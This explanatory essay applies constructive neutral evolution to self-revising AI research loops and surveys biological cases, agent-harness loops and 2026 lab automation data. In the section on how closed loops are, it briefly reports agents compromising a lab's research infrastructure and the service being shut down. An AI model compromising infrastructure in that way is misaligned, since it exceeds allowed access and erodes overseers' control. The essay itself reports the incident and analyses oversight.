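# Undirected accumulation of complexity in open-ended AI research loops

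## Drift, selection and AI systems that revise their own work

In an AI loop, an AI system's outputs, such as code, prompts, tools or findings, become the starting point for its next round of work. For example, a coding agent might rewrite its own tools, then use the new tools to rewrite itself again. If the outputs are experiments, algorithms, proofs, papers or improvements to AI systems, the process is a research loop. Researchers call a loop open-ended when they intend it to keep producing new and learnable things with no fixed final goal.

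An AI research loop can run for many rounds and keep much of what it makes. Some additions improve the system at its task. Others may remain without helping, such as a function that only another leftover function calls, or a line in a prompt that guards against an error newer models no longer make. If an AI system keeps building on its own outputs, does useless complexity accumulate, and what would stop it? Biologists have asked similar questions about living cells, and part of their answer is constructive neutral evolution (CNE), in which a system gains parts and dependencies that give no advantage when they arise but are hard to lose later. Whether AI loops gather complexity in the same way depends on how they generate, pass on and filter changes, and evolutionary biology has terms for these processes.

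### Ten copies of a recipe

Suppose a bakery keeps ten handwritten copies of a bread recipe. Every month the bakers write out ten new copies, each from whichever old copy they happen to pick up, and throw the old ones away. They make mistakes and small edits as they write, and the resulting differences among the copies are variation. A baker who works from an edited copy reproduces the edit too, which is inheritance. Without inheritance, changes could not accumulate, because each month's edits would be lost when the old copies were thrown away.

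Some edits change the bread. One baker adds a line about letting the dough rise overnight, the loaves improve, and the others start choosing that sheet to copy. A few months later, all ten sheets carry the line. This is positive selection, the retention of a change because it improves performance. Another baker writes ten spoons of salt instead of one, and the bakers throw that sheet out after a single loaf. This is purifying selection, the removal of changes that break something that already works. Purifying selection keeps the recipe as good as it was but doesn't make it shorter, because nobody throws out a sheet over a useless line that doesn't affect the bread.

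Quanta Magazine's *The Surprising Origins of Life's Complexity* describes counterparts of both processes in animals. The genes for smell receptors in mammals have duplicated repeatedly, and the mutated duplicates let the animals detect more odours, so selection favoured the larger set. Mice and dogs now have more than 1,000 such genes. A mutation that deforms a neck vertebra and makes the head hard to turn tends to disappear, because animals that carry it die before they reproduce.

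Many edits neither help nor harm. If a baker replaces "mix" with "stir" in a recipe, the bread comes out the same. This is a neutral change, one whose effect on performance is zero or too small for the selection process to act on. For example, if an edit improves the bread very slightly, and the bakers judge each recipe by one loaf from an uneven oven, they cannot tell the improvement from luck.

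Neutral changes are subject to drift, which is change that comes from chance and not from differences in performance. Drift can spread a wording to every sheet in the drawer. Each month some sheets happen to get copied twice and others not at all, so after enough months all ten sheets descend from one of today's ten. If the wording has no effect on the bread, every sheet has the same chance of being that ancestor. A new neutral wording on one sheet therefore has one chance in ten of ending up on all of them, or 1/*N* in a drawer of *N* sheets.

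Let *u* be the average number of new neutral edits on a freshly written sheet. The bakers then introduce *N* × *u* of them each month, and each has a 1/*N* chance of taking over. In the long run, the recipe therefore gains *N* × *u* × 1/*N* = *u* permanent edits a month, regardless of how many sheets the drawer holds. If one new sheet in five carries a new neutral edit, the recipe permanently changes about once every five months. The same arithmetic applies to neutral mutations in genes.

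Drift alone has no direction, though, so "stir" can become "mix" again. For the recipe to get longer by chance, the bakers must add harmless lines more often than they delete them. A tendency to produce some kinds of change more often than others is called a variation bias.

### Four things called complexity

Daniel McShea, a paleobiologist at Duke University, told Quanta Magazine that vague definitions have held back work on the evolution of complexity. He said biologists "don't know what they mean by the word." McShea and his Duke colleague Robert Brandon proposed measuring complexity by counting types of parts. A sponge has perhaps six types of cell, while the human retina alone has about 60 kinds of neuron. Critics replied that this is not what most people mean by complexity, because the parts of an eye also work together and each has its own job. Software supports the critics' point,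 since nobody would call a folder of a thousand unrelated scripts an intricate machine, even though it has many parts.

At least four different measures are called complexity. One is the number of parts, such as the functions in a program or the tools an agent can call. Another is the number of dependencies, where one part doesn't work without another. A third is the length of the shortest complete description of the system. A line repeated a million times can be described in a few words, while a million random digits need a description nearly a million digits long. No general procedure finds the shortest description, so people use the size of a compressed file instead or, more crudely, the number of lines of code. The fourth is how hard the system is for a person to understand, roughly the time a competent reader needs before they can predict what a change to it will do.

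A system can become more complex by one of these measures and less complex by another. Suppose a program has the same 20-line routine pasted into ten places, 200 lines in all, and a programmer replaces each copy with a one-line call to a shared function. The code shrinks to 30 lines and ten routines become one, but ten places now depend on the shared function, and an error in it breaks all ten. The compressed file hardly changes size, because ten identical copies compress to little more space than one. Most readers would find the new version easier to understand. If the programmer then removes the comments and shortens every name to a single letter, the text gets shorter still and the parts and dependencies stay the same, but the code becomes much harder to understand.

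CNE is a claim about parts and dependencies. Bloat is growth in program size without a matching gain in performance. People who need to oversee an AI system care most about whether they can still read it. Dependencies, size and readability are different properties, so measuring one is not enough to establish the others.

### How a loop runs

In each round of an AI loop, the system, usually a language model with some software around it, proposes a change to the current version, builds the changed version and tests it. The system then keeps or discards the result according to a rule, and the next round starts from whichever version remains. The proposals supply variation, the kept version provides inheritance, and the test and the rule together provide selection. The bakers' slips were accidents, whereas a language model usually proposes a change in order to fix something.

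*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that revises an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model that make it an agent. In each round, the program picks two parent agents from an archive and combines their records: the patches already in their harnesses, a failed attempt at a coding task, and the log and outcome of that attempt. A language model reads these records and writes directions for changing the workflow, tools or prompts. Another model turns the directions into a patch, and the patched agent then attempts a set of programming tasks.

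Selection enters this loop at two points, and they differ in strength. The rule for staying in the archive is lenient. The program discards an agent that fails to compile or solves none of ten trial tasks, so a child that solves one of the ten stays, even if its parent solved six. Choosing parents is stricter. The program ranks agents by

score = α × √nov

where α is the agent's performance on coding tasks and nov is its novelty, the average distance between its pattern of solved and unsolved tasks and the patterns of its four most similar neighbours. Performance counts for more, but not for everything. An agent that solves 60% of tasks with a novelty of 0.25 scores 0.30, and one that solves 50% with a novelty of 0.49 scores 0.35 and ranks above it.

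After 30 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, had risen from 20.0% to 71.0%. The same team got 56.7% from its version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier self-modifying agent. Weng and colleagues also switched both systems to a stronger language model for the last third of the run, so the harness changes may not account for the whole rise. Both terms of the selection formula depend only on which tasks the agent solves. Useless complexity, such as an extra tool or a redundant check that doesn't affect those results, changes neither term, so selection in this loop doesn't act on it.

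Loops differ in what they revise, and this affects how easily people can remove the complexity they add. Some revise a single program, such as a scheduling routine, while the model and harness stay fixed. The tests are often quick, and a person can restore any earlier version. Other loops revise the harness that produces the revisions, so one change can alter every later proposal. Still others revise model weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They may fine-tune a model on data that it generated, or apply reinforcement learning to filtered feedback. If the architecture is fixed, the number of weights does not grow, so any added complexity has to lie in how the weights depend on one another, and nobody can delete it the way a programmer deletes a function.

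The broadest loops revise a body of research. Agents propose hypotheses, design experiments and discover algorithms, then build on the results. The weak point is validation. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats checking AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science. A test can reveal a faulty program patch within minutes, but a mistaken finding can serve as a premise for months before somebody repeats the experiment.

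### How closed the loops are in late 2026

A loop is closed to the extent that no person has to supply its proposals, run its tests or decide what to keep. The leading laboratories have automated much of the work but have not closed the loop.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components were becoming automated while humans remained involved. As of September, AI made 91.3% of the company's code changes, but about 88% of changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. According to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, a merge request (a bundle of changes submitted for inclusion in the shared code) counts as fully autonomous if a person gave fewer than three rounds of instruction, and only 11.9% met that standard.

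The cut-off is crude. A request that took three short instructions falls among the 88% even if AI wrote every line of it, while a request that took two counts as fully autonomous. The measure tracks how often people had to talk to the agent, and gives little idea of how much of the code they read.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the company's research into phases: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. Agent use grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI considers that it now has an automated "research intern", able to carry out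 well-defined tasks under direction, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. They can also shut systems down, as they did in July with the service that ran the company's training environments, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The phrase here means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs on its own, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). A few days earlier,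 Kavukcuoglu had said that agents now control a share of the company's computing budget and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model, according to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026). The company has not disclosed the size of that share, and Kavukcuoglu described full recursive self-improvement as still far away.

These remarks are hard to reconcile with October's "no significant acceleration", though not impossible. AI can do much of the work behind a new model while the overall pace stays near its old trend, if progress is limited by the steps that people still do or that wait on computing power. The October report is a formal assessment, while the November remarks came from an executive after four model releases in five weeks, which is a reason to give the report more weight. But the report is also older, and agents' share of the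 work kept rising that year. Outside researchers have not settled the question either. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where some experts saw a path to full automation and others saw a mundane extension of existing software. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that most available data come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much real research AI has taken over.

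Useless complexity can build up without a closed loop. A person who gives an agent three rounds of instruction steers the result but may never read it line by line. If the accepted merge request contains a harmless surplus function, the next agent starts from code that includes it. People at both companies still choose the projects, but that is a much coarser filter than choosing which lines of code to keep.

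## How constructive neutral evolution builds complexity

A part that nothing depends on, like a harmless line in the bakers' recipe, can disappear as easily as it appeared. CNE describes how such a part can become necessary.

The process starts with a part, A, that does a job on its own. Another part, B, happens to bind to A without affecting the job. Then A acquires a mutation that would normally disable it, but B compensates, for instance by holding A in the right shape. The mutated A works as well as the old one, so the mutation is neutral and can spread through the whole population by drift. Once it has, A cannot work without B, and the same job takes two parts instead of one.

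*How a Neutral Evolutionary Ratchet Can Build Cellular Complexity* (Lukeš, Archibald and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from the bread mould *Neurospora*. Some of its genes contain introns, stretches that must be removed from a gene's RNA copy before the cell can make a protein from it. Certain introns cut themselves out, but some of those in *Neurospora* can do so only with the help of an enzyme whose main job is to attach an amino acid to its carrier RNA. Lukeš and colleagues propose that the enzyme first bound to the intron by chance and stabilized it, which allowed the intron to accumulate mutations that would otherwise have destroyed its ability to cut itself out.

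### RNA editing, step by step

A much larger case comes from trypanosomes, single-celled parasites, some of which cause sleeping sickness. A cell normally copies a gene into RNA, then reads the RNA three letters at a time to build a protein. In trypanosomes, many mitochondrial genes lack letters needed to encode their proteins, so the cell edits the RNA copy, mostly by inserting the letter U, the RNA counterpart of T in DNA. Short molecules called guide RNAs pair with the copy and determine where each U goes. In *Trypanosoma brucei*, more than 1,000 guide RNAs direct 2,965 insertions and 318 deletions, and the editing requires more than 70 proteins. The results are ordinary proteins that other organisms make without any editing.

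*On the possibility of constructive neutral evolution* (Stoltzfus, 1999) extended an earlier proposal by Patrick Covello and Michael Gray for how this system could have arisen without any benefit. At first the gene is complete. The cell accidentally duplicates a fragment of it and copies the fragment in the reverse direction, producing a short RNA that pairs with the gene's own RNA. The cell already has enzymes, used for other purposes, that can cut RNA, add U's and rejoin the ends. The short RNA has no function because no letters are missing from the gene.

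Then a mutation deletes a T from the gene. Without editing, every three-letter codon after the gap would shift by one letter, and the protein would be nonsense. But the guide RNA still carries the original sequence, so the enzymes insert the missing U and the protein is normal. The deletion is therefore neutral and can spread by drift. Once it has spread, a cell that loses the guide RNA can no longer make the protein.

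Each guide RNA must be older than the gaps it fills. If the cell had copied a guide from the gene after the deletion, the guide would lack the same letter and could not restore it. This rules out the order biologists have often described, in which the damage came first and editing evolved later to correct it.

Other cases leave no such record. Paul Paukstelis and Alan Lambowitz, biochemists who studied the *Neurospora* intron, described the enzyme's binding as a remedy for defects the intron already had. Lukeš and colleagues object that those defects would have put the intron's carriers at a serious disadvantage, so it was unlikely to spread before the remedy existed. Their argument is good but not decisive, because a harmful mutation can spread if temporary conditions mask it or if it sits close to a beneficial mutation on the same DNA, as Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021) note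 in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*.

The weakest part of the trypanosome explanation is its account of the editing machinery. Stoltzfus has to assume that the enzymes could already work together, and concedes that this is hard to test because it happened only once.

### Why a further step is likelier than a return

*Constructive neutral evolution* (Stoltzfus, 2012) uses a numerical example to show why RNA editing tends to spread. If a guide RNA covers 30 U's, the gene can lose any of the 30 corresponding T's without harm. After it loses one, a single insertion at exactly the right place would make the guide unnecessary again, while any of 29 further deletions would make the gene more dependent on it.

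The enzymes that copy DNA add a second push, because they typically drop single letters several times more often than they insert them. Let *r* be the number of deletions for every insertion, and *n* the number of letters the guide covers. A step from one edited site to two is then

*r* × (*n* − 1)

times as likely as a step back to none. With *n* = 30 and *r* = 10, that is 290 times. Stoltzfus estimated *r* at about 10 from a stretch of one trypanosome gene in which 74 of the 81 U's come from editing. The estimate takes for granted that the model is right and that the gene has had time to settle. Nobody had measured the copying enzyme's actual bias in 1999, so the figure of 10 was a prediction that a measurement could refute.

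The tendency toward more editing weakens as more sites become edited. When the gene has lost 15 of its 30 T's, 15 more can be lost and 15 can be regained, so only the copying bias still favours more editing. On average, growth stops when there are *r* edited sites for each unedited one, which for *r* = 10 means about 27 of the 30. Single sites can still revert, but the cell needs the guide as long as one edited site remains. The chance that all *n* of a guide's sites are unedited at once is 1/(*r* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a short guide with *n* = 12 and a mild bias of *r* = 4, that is about one in 244 million.

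There are two kinds of variation bias here. The copying enzymes tend to drop letters, which is a mutational bias. There are also 29 ways forward and only one way back, which Stoltzfus calls a systemic bias. This bias exists even if all individual mutations are equally likely, because there are more possible states in one direction than in the other.

Systemic bias is extreme in some ciliates, single-celled organisms that keep a reserve copy of their genes for reproduction and build a working copy from it. In the reserve copy, the segments of a gene are often out of order or reversed. The process that removes unwanted DNA between the segments also happens to put them back in order, so scrambling does no harm. A gene with eight segments has one correct arrangement and 5,160,959 scrambled ones. Once a gene is scrambled, random changes are far more likely to produce another scrambled arrangement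 than to restore the correct one.

Stoltzfus compares this to the cords behind a desk. Somebody who moves the printer to make room for the mouse has a good reason, and the cords get tangled anyway, because there is only one untangled arrangement and a great many tangled ones. The cords would get just as tangled if the person moved things around for no reason at all. In general, if two kinds of change compete, then

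relative rate = (how often the first arises ÷ how often the second arises) × (the first's chance of spreading ÷ the second's chance of spreading)

If changes that add a dependency arise four times as often as changes that remove one, and both are equally likely to spread, the additions that spread will outnumber the removals four to one. This holds for neutral changes, and for beneficial ones if the benefits are the same size. A removal would need four times an addition's chance of spreading to cancel the bias. Complexity can therefore build up as a side effect of real improvements. That is not strictly neutral evolution, but the trend toward complexity still comes from the bias in which changes arise.

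This kind of complexity can sometimes be reversed. Stoltzfus notes that a ciliate could undo all the scrambling of a gene in one step by copying the working version into the reserve. This would be very rare, but it would not require reversing the mutations one at a time.

### Three ingredients and a second vocabulary

Stoltzfus's scheme has three ingredients. Excess capacity is an ability the system has but does not yet need, such as the one the guide RNA provides before the first deletion. Epistasis, or interaction between mutations, means that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. Deleting a T is ruinous unless the guide is present, and losing the guide is harmless until a T has been deleted. Variation bias makes steps in one direction more frequent. Without excess capacity, selection would remove the first damaging mutation. Without interactions, the surplus part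 would never become necessary, and without a bias, the steps would have no consistent direction.

All three are present when a cell duplicates a gene. Suppose the cell needs 100 units of the gene's activity and each copy supplies 100, so the second copy is excess capacity. A mutation can now cut the first copy to 60 units without harm, and another can cut the second to 50. The two copies still supply 110 units together, but the cell now needs both. Mutations that weaken a gene are much more common than mutations that strengthen it, so this outcome is more likely than a return to one full-strength copy.

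Stoltzfus and a colleague simulated the process in populations of 100 individuals, each with two full-strength copies of a gene. An individual died if the copies' combined activity fell below that of one full-strength copy. The populations soon lost one of the two copies when mutations could only destroy a copy, but when mutations could also weaken one, roughly 10–30% of the pairs became permanent within a few million generations. In salmon and their relatives, whose ancestors duplicated their whole genome 50 to 100 million years ago, about half of the duplicate pairs examined are still detectable. Mutual weakening might explain some of those pairs, but given the simulated rates, it probably doesn't explain all of them.

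A group around Michael Gray, Julius Lukeš and Ford Doolittle describes the same process using the term "presuppression", which means that an existing part makes a mutation harmless before the mutation occurs. The guide RNA presuppresses the deletions in this sense. *Irremediable complexity?* (Gray, Lukeš and colleagues, 2010) takes its title from the result. The title plays on "irreducible complexity", the argument that some biological machines need all their parts and so cannot have evolved step by step. CNE gives such machines a way to evolve, because their parts need not have been indispensable when they were added. The group also likens large molecular machines to "runaway bureaucracy", in which more and more participants become necessary for a task that was once simple.

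The geneticist Hermann Muller had described a similar scheme in a 1918 paper on fruit flies. In Muller's version, an organism first gains a part that is useful but not essential, and then other parts change in ways that rely on it, until the organism cannot do without it. The second step is the same in CNE, but the new part can be useless when it first appears.

Parts can become more dependent on each other without becoming more numerous. Brunet and Doolittle (2018), in *The generality of Constructive Neutral Evolution*, argue that dependency is the only thing CNE necessarily produces. Their example is the mitochondrion, which descends from a free-living bacterium that moved into another cell. The two now depend on each other completely, but the original pair may well have had more components than the resulting cell.

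### Purifying selection preserves what it did not build

The "neutral" in CNE means only that positive selection is absent. Purifying selection operates throughout, and without it the dependencies would not last.

In the trypanosome, the guide RNA compensates for deletions of T's, and purifying selection removes mutations that the guide cannot compensate for, so the protein keeps working. Once a deletion has spread, the protein requires the guide, and cells that lose the guide die out just as cells with a broken protein do. Selection for the protein's original function therefore preserves the guide, even though selection never favored adding it.

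In *The role of purifying selection in the origin and maintenance of complex function*, Brunet, Doolittle and Bielawski (2021) separate why a trait arose from why it persists. They consider two proteins that stabilize each other and have each collected mutations that would make them unstable alone. Losing both proteins at once might do no harm, and might even save the cell some resources. But losing either one by itself is harmful, and the two genes usually lie far apart, so one mutation rarely removes both. Selection can only act on variants that occur. Brunet and colleagues argue that if a population did include individuals that could do without a complex trait built by constructive neutral evolution, those individuals would have the advantage.

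This limits what biologists can learn by removing a part. If a cell dies without a protein, the cell needs that protein now, but the experiment does not show whether the protein was an improvement when it arrived. One example is the spliceosome, which cuts most introns out of RNA in animals, plants and fungi. It consists of five small RNAs and more than a hundred proteins, and cells cannot live without it. Yet the introns it removes appear to descend from introns that cut themselves out, and measurements that Stoltzfus collected suggest that the spliceosome is slower than self-splicing introns. Cells now use it in other ways too, such as to make several proteins from one gene. Those uses may help explain why the spliceosome persists, but they arose too late to explain its origin.

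Brunet and colleagues think that most of the spliceosome arose neutrally and that selection later tuned some of its proteins, but they concede that the contribution of CNE to such structures is unknown and hard to establish. Part of the difficulty is that a different history can produce the same result. Drift sometimes spreads a mildly harmful mutation, and positive selection then favours a second mutation that compensates for it. Two parts again depend on each other, and researchers can't distinguish this from presuppression without knowing which change came first. In some cases, they can establish the order in the laboratory by rebuilding ancestral proteins or watching the changes happen.

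### A model with two rates

A small model shows how far dependencies accumulate. Suppose a system has 100 possible dependencies and starts with none. In each generation, every absent dependency forms with probability 0.01 and every present one dissolves with probability 0.001. Each probability covers the whole event, from the mutation to its spread through the population. If *D* is the expected number of dependencies now, the expected number in the next generation is

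*D* + 0.01 × (100 − *D*) − 0.001 × *D*

The first generation adds one dependency on average. As they accumulate, fewer remain to form and more can dissolve. At 50, the system gains 0.5 per generation and loses 0.05. Gains and losses balance when

*D* = 100 × 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 91

The system gets halfway there in about 63 generations and reaches about 90 dependencies after 400. Individual dependencies still change after that: about one forms and one dissolves every eleven generations.

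If the two rates are swapped, so that dependencies form with probability 0.001 and dissolve with probability 0.01, the expected number settles at 100 × 0.001/0.011, or about 9. A system that had already reached 91 would fall to about 36 within 100 generations and then approach 9. The same process that built up the dependencies now removes most of them, without any selection for simplicity. With equal rates, the number settles at 50. The final level depends only on the ratio of the two rates, while their size determines how quickly the system reaches it. RNA editing follows the same rule, with *r* as the ratio.

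Lukeš and colleagues write that an increase is unavoidable if there are more ways for dependence to grow than to shrink. A system that starts with no dependencies is almost guaranteed some increase even without that bias, because it has none to lose. With the rates of gain and loss swapped, the number of dependencies still rises from zero to 9 out of 100. The variation bias determines whether the number levels off there or at 91.

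According to Vosseberg and Snel (2017), in *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis*, the last common ancestor of all cells with a nucleus already had a spliceosome with around 80 proteins. The spliceosome later became more complex in animals and plants, and simpler in lineages whose genomes shrank. This simplification shows that cells can lose such dependencies over time, but not that a change in variation bias was responsible, because selection for a smaller genome could have had the same effect.

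Neither version of the model can grow past its 100 possible dependencies. Unlimited growth requires a continuing supply of new possible dependencies. If two more become possible in every generation, the system eventually gains 2 × 0.01/0.011, or about 1.8 dependencies per generation, at the original rates. With the rates swapped, it gains about 0.18. A bias towards simplicity thus slows the growth tenfold but doesn't stop it, because the system still acquires a small share of the possible dependencies, and their number keeps growing.

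In cells, new parts can provide this supply because each one adds something to bind to. The ribosome, which builds proteins, has a core of RNA with proteins attached. Some of these proteins bind the RNA directly, while others attach only where earlier proteins are already in place. The ribosome of the bacterium *E. coli* has 55 proteins. Ribosomes in the mitochondria of trypanosomes have 133, but their RNA is less than half as long, and new proteins occupy places where RNA used to be. Lukeš and colleagues suggest that CNE could explain this exchange, with proteins making the loss of RNA harmless and then becoming indispensable.

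Gene duplication is another source of new parts. Vosseberg and Snel find that the spliceosome gained many of its proteins through duplication before the last common ancestor, and that it grew in rapid bursts followed by stagnation or simplification. The model would produce this pattern if new possible dependencies also arrived in bursts. With a fixed stock of parts, the model would not produce steady growth, even with a strong bias towards complexity.

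## Evidence from cells, behaviour and digital organisms

People can easily invent a neutral history for almost any complicated structure, so a plausible story is weak evidence for CNE. A convincing case would show that an ancestor did the same job with fewer parts, that the extra dependency formed without a measurable gain, and that the simpler design still works. Biologists can sometimes check this in the laboratory by comparing a protein's sequence across many living species, inferring the most probable sequence in a common ancestor, and building the ancestral protein to see what it can do. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues call this direct approach the "gold standard" for testing neutral histories.

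### A ring that gained a part

Cells acidify some of their compartments with the V-ATPase, a pump that uses a rotating ring of proteins to move protons across a membrane. In animals and most other organisms with a cell nucleus, the ring contains two kinds of protein. Fungi need three, called Vma3, Vma11 and Vma16. In *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012) investigated how the third kind became necessary.

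Vma3 and Vma11 descend from one gene that duplicated before the last common ancestor of all fungi, about 800 million years ago. Finnigan and colleagues used 139 sequences from living species to infer the protein that existed before the duplication. They then put its gene into baker's yeast that could not grow in high concentrations of calcium because it lacked modern ring proteins. The ancestral protein restored growth in yeast without Vma3 and in yeast without Vma11. Together with a reconstructed ancestor of Vma16, it restored growth in yeast that lacked all three modern proteins. A ring with two kinds of protein can therefore work even in a modern fungus.

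Fungi now need all three proteins because of how they fit together. Each protein in the ring has to stick to a neighbour on either side. The researchers tethered reconstructed proteins to one side of Vma16 or the other and found that the ancestral protein worked on both sides. After the duplication, one descendant worked only on the clockwise side and the other only on the anticlockwise side, so the ring could no longer close without both. The two lineages had collected 25 and 31 amino-acid changes, but one change from each reproduced most of the effect. When the researchers introduced these two changes separately into the ancestral protein, one abolished its ability to replace Vma3, and the other sharply reduced its ability to replace Vma11.

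Finnigan and colleagues took the ring to have six proteins. Later descriptions count eight or ten, but this doesn't affect the finding that the ring went from two kinds of protein to three. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* identifies at least eight other duplications that resemble the split between Vma3 and Vma11, so something similar may have happened elsewhere. Such repetition doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because it would be expected both if a few common mutations are enough to create the dependency and if the split brought the same advantage each time.

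### Water-repelling surfaces

Many proteins work in pairs or larger groups. *A hydrophobic ratchet entrenches molecular complexes* (Hochberg, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how these groups can persist without being useful, although biologists usually assume that they are useful. When two proteins stick together, the surfaces between them no longer touch water. Mutations tend to produce hydrophobic (water-repelling) amino acids at these sites. On an exposed surface, too many of these amino acids make a protein unstable and cause it to clump with others, so selection removes them. Between two paired proteins they do no harm and can accumulate until the proteins depend on each other.

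Hochberg and colleagues tested this on steroid hormone receptors, proteins that switch genes on in response to hormones such as oestrogen. They reconstructed ancient receptors from this family, whose common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago. According to the Max Planck Institute in Marburg's *Molecular time travel* (2020), pairing did not change how well the reconstructed receptors worked. Yet exposing the surface between the paired proteins made them less stable and caused clumping. The researchers also examined a database of hundreds of families of proteins that form groups and found signs of the same process in most of them.

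Those signs show that separation would now be harmful, but they don't establish why each group first formed. *An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes*, a later survey of groups of identical proteins, supports part of the argument. It concludes that in a significant fraction of these groups, grouping probably contributes nothing to biochemical function. But amino acids at the contact surfaces tend to change together, probably because selection preserves correct assembly. Mutation produces some hydrophobic amino acids, such as cysteine, far more often than they appear at these surfaces, so purifying selection evidently limits the bias.

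Groups can also separate again. *Structural plasticity enables evolution and innovation of RuBisCO assemblies* describes a test of the ratchet on RuBisCO, an enzyme that captures carbon dioxide, and reports that its flexible structure allows groups of six to revert to pairs. Not every neutral change becomes hard to undo, either. *Entrenchment and contingency in neutral protein evolution with epistasis* reports simulations of a protein domain in which ancestor and descendant had an average of 52 differences. Reversing these one at a time made the protein worse about as often as better. Reversing one amino acid is a much smaller change than exposing a whole water-repelling surface, so this result is compatible with Hochberg's. But it does mean that dependence can't be inferred from a long history of neutral change alone and has to be measured in each case.

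### Two broken copies, one working enzyme

Reconstructing an ancestor shows one path evolution took, but not how many other paths would have led to the same kind of dependency. In *Compensatory mutations potentiate constructive neutral evolution by gene duplication*, Després, Dubé and colleagues (2024) estimated this number for Fcy1, a yeast enzyme made of two identical proteins, by looking for pairs of mutations in which either mutation alone disables the enzyme but the two together restore it.

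The experiment used two growth tests. The drug 5-FC harms yeast with a working copy of the enzyme Fcy1, while a medium with cytosine but no uracil supports growth only if Fcy1 works. The researchers made libraries of yeast with single amino-acid changes in Fcy1 and used the drug to select the broken versions. They then mated these yeast to produce offspring with two broken copies of the gene, which they grew on the cytosine medium. They found 207 different pairs of broken copies that worked together.

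The structure of one pair shows how two mutations that each disable the enzyme can together leave it working. Fcy1 consists of two proteins, each with an active site, the pocket where the reaction takes place. One mutation destroys its own protein's pocket. The other adds a bulky amino acid that stops the neighbouring protein's pocket from closing. Neither pocket works if both proteins have the same mutation, but if each has a different one, both mutations damage the same pocket and the other works normally. The cell then needs both genes, because either one alone produces only enzymes that don't work.

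This counts as neutral only if the new pair supports growth as well as the original enzyme did. Of 34 pairs tested, six let yeast grow indistinguishably from yeast with one intact gene, and 17 did so with 50% more cytosine in the medium. Most pairs therefore measurably impaired growth under the original conditions, and a fairly small change in the environment hid that impairment for about a third of the 34.

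After a duplication, the second mutation could also hit the copy that is already broken. Després and colleagues tested 23 combinations of two mutations in the same copy, and none restored the enzyme. However, some of these doubly broken copies could still work with a differently broken partner. The two genes can therefore sometimes still become dependent on each other after a second hit to the same copy, if the cell hasn't lost that copy by then.

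The researchers selected the working pairs themselves, so the experiment shows that many such pairs are available, but not how often drift would produce them. A duplicate may usually just stop working. The editors' assessment of *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*, an experiment on how duplicated genes evolve, describes harmful mutations rapidly inactivating one of the two copies. Chou, Houghton and colleagues (2024), in *Constructive neutral evolution of homodimer to heterodimer transition*, also note that the Fcy1 gene has duplicated several times in nature without the copies becoming an inseparable pair in any known yeast. Either the broken copy usually disappears too soon for such a pair to form, or the change reduces fitness in ways that the laboratory tests miss.

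### Ratchets and wandering

In a computer model, the experimenter can switch selection off and repeat the same history many times. *Neutrally Evolving Interlocking Complexity in the Quandary Den* (Walsh, 2026) uses a digital organism to compare neutral routes to complexity. The organism's genome contains one or more genes, and each gene encodes a list of moves and attacks for a character on a grid. The characters form a team against opponents that stay in place and fire in fixed directions. The team does best if it depletes the opponents' health without losing its own.

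Each trial first runs from a single random gene, 512 letters long, until a genome reaches the maximum score. After that, every reproduction has a 1% chance of adding a gene and a separate 1% chance of removing one, so variation favours neither. In some trials, purifying selection discards any offspring that scores below its parent. In others, every offspring survives, which tests a proposal by McShea and Brandon that complexity tends to increase even without selection. Walsh ran 64 trials for each combination of conditions, varying, for example, whether new genes were duplicates or random sequences and whether teammates could hit each other.

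After 4,096 generations, genomes under purifying selection had usually gained fewer genes than genomes without it, because selection rejected many additions that lowered the score. In a few conditions, though, genomes under selection gained more genes, and the number of essential genes, those whose removal lowers the score, was never smaller with selection than without it.

Two kinds of interlocking complexity appeared. In subfunctionalization, the team divides the necessary attacks among more and more characters, so each gene contributes less. The team needs many of its genes, but a new random gene could generally replace any one of them. In masking, an extra character helps end the game sooner. Any attacks on teammates that would have come later never happen, so selection cannot remove them from the genome. If the extra character disappears, the game lasts longer and the teammates start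 hitting each other. Removing one gene can lower the score by more than the maximum score, and each added gene can allow more of these hidden attacks to accumulate.

Walsh used the model to distinguish a ratchet from random wandering through possible configurations. Suppose 100 three-gene genomes work perfectly, and each would still work with any of 50 harmless fourth genes. There are then 5,000 working four-gene genomes. A process that wanders at random among the working genomes will spend 50 times as long at four genes as at three, even if it can always go back to three. A ratchet has a stronger effect, because it holds the genome at a size where working versions are rarer than at smaller sizes.

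To test whether evolution was merely wandering, Walsh generated 65,536 random genomes for each number of genes in each condition and counted the ones that worked. If it was, the evolved genomes should eventually have the same distribution of sizes as the working random ones. In two of the 24 conditions, the evolved genomes had more genes than expected. In both, the new genes began as duplicates, all characters started in the same place, and teammates could hit each other. These were the conditions in which masking appeared. For characters that attacked at close range, perfect random genomes were so rare that Walsh had to accept half the maximum score as working in this comparison.

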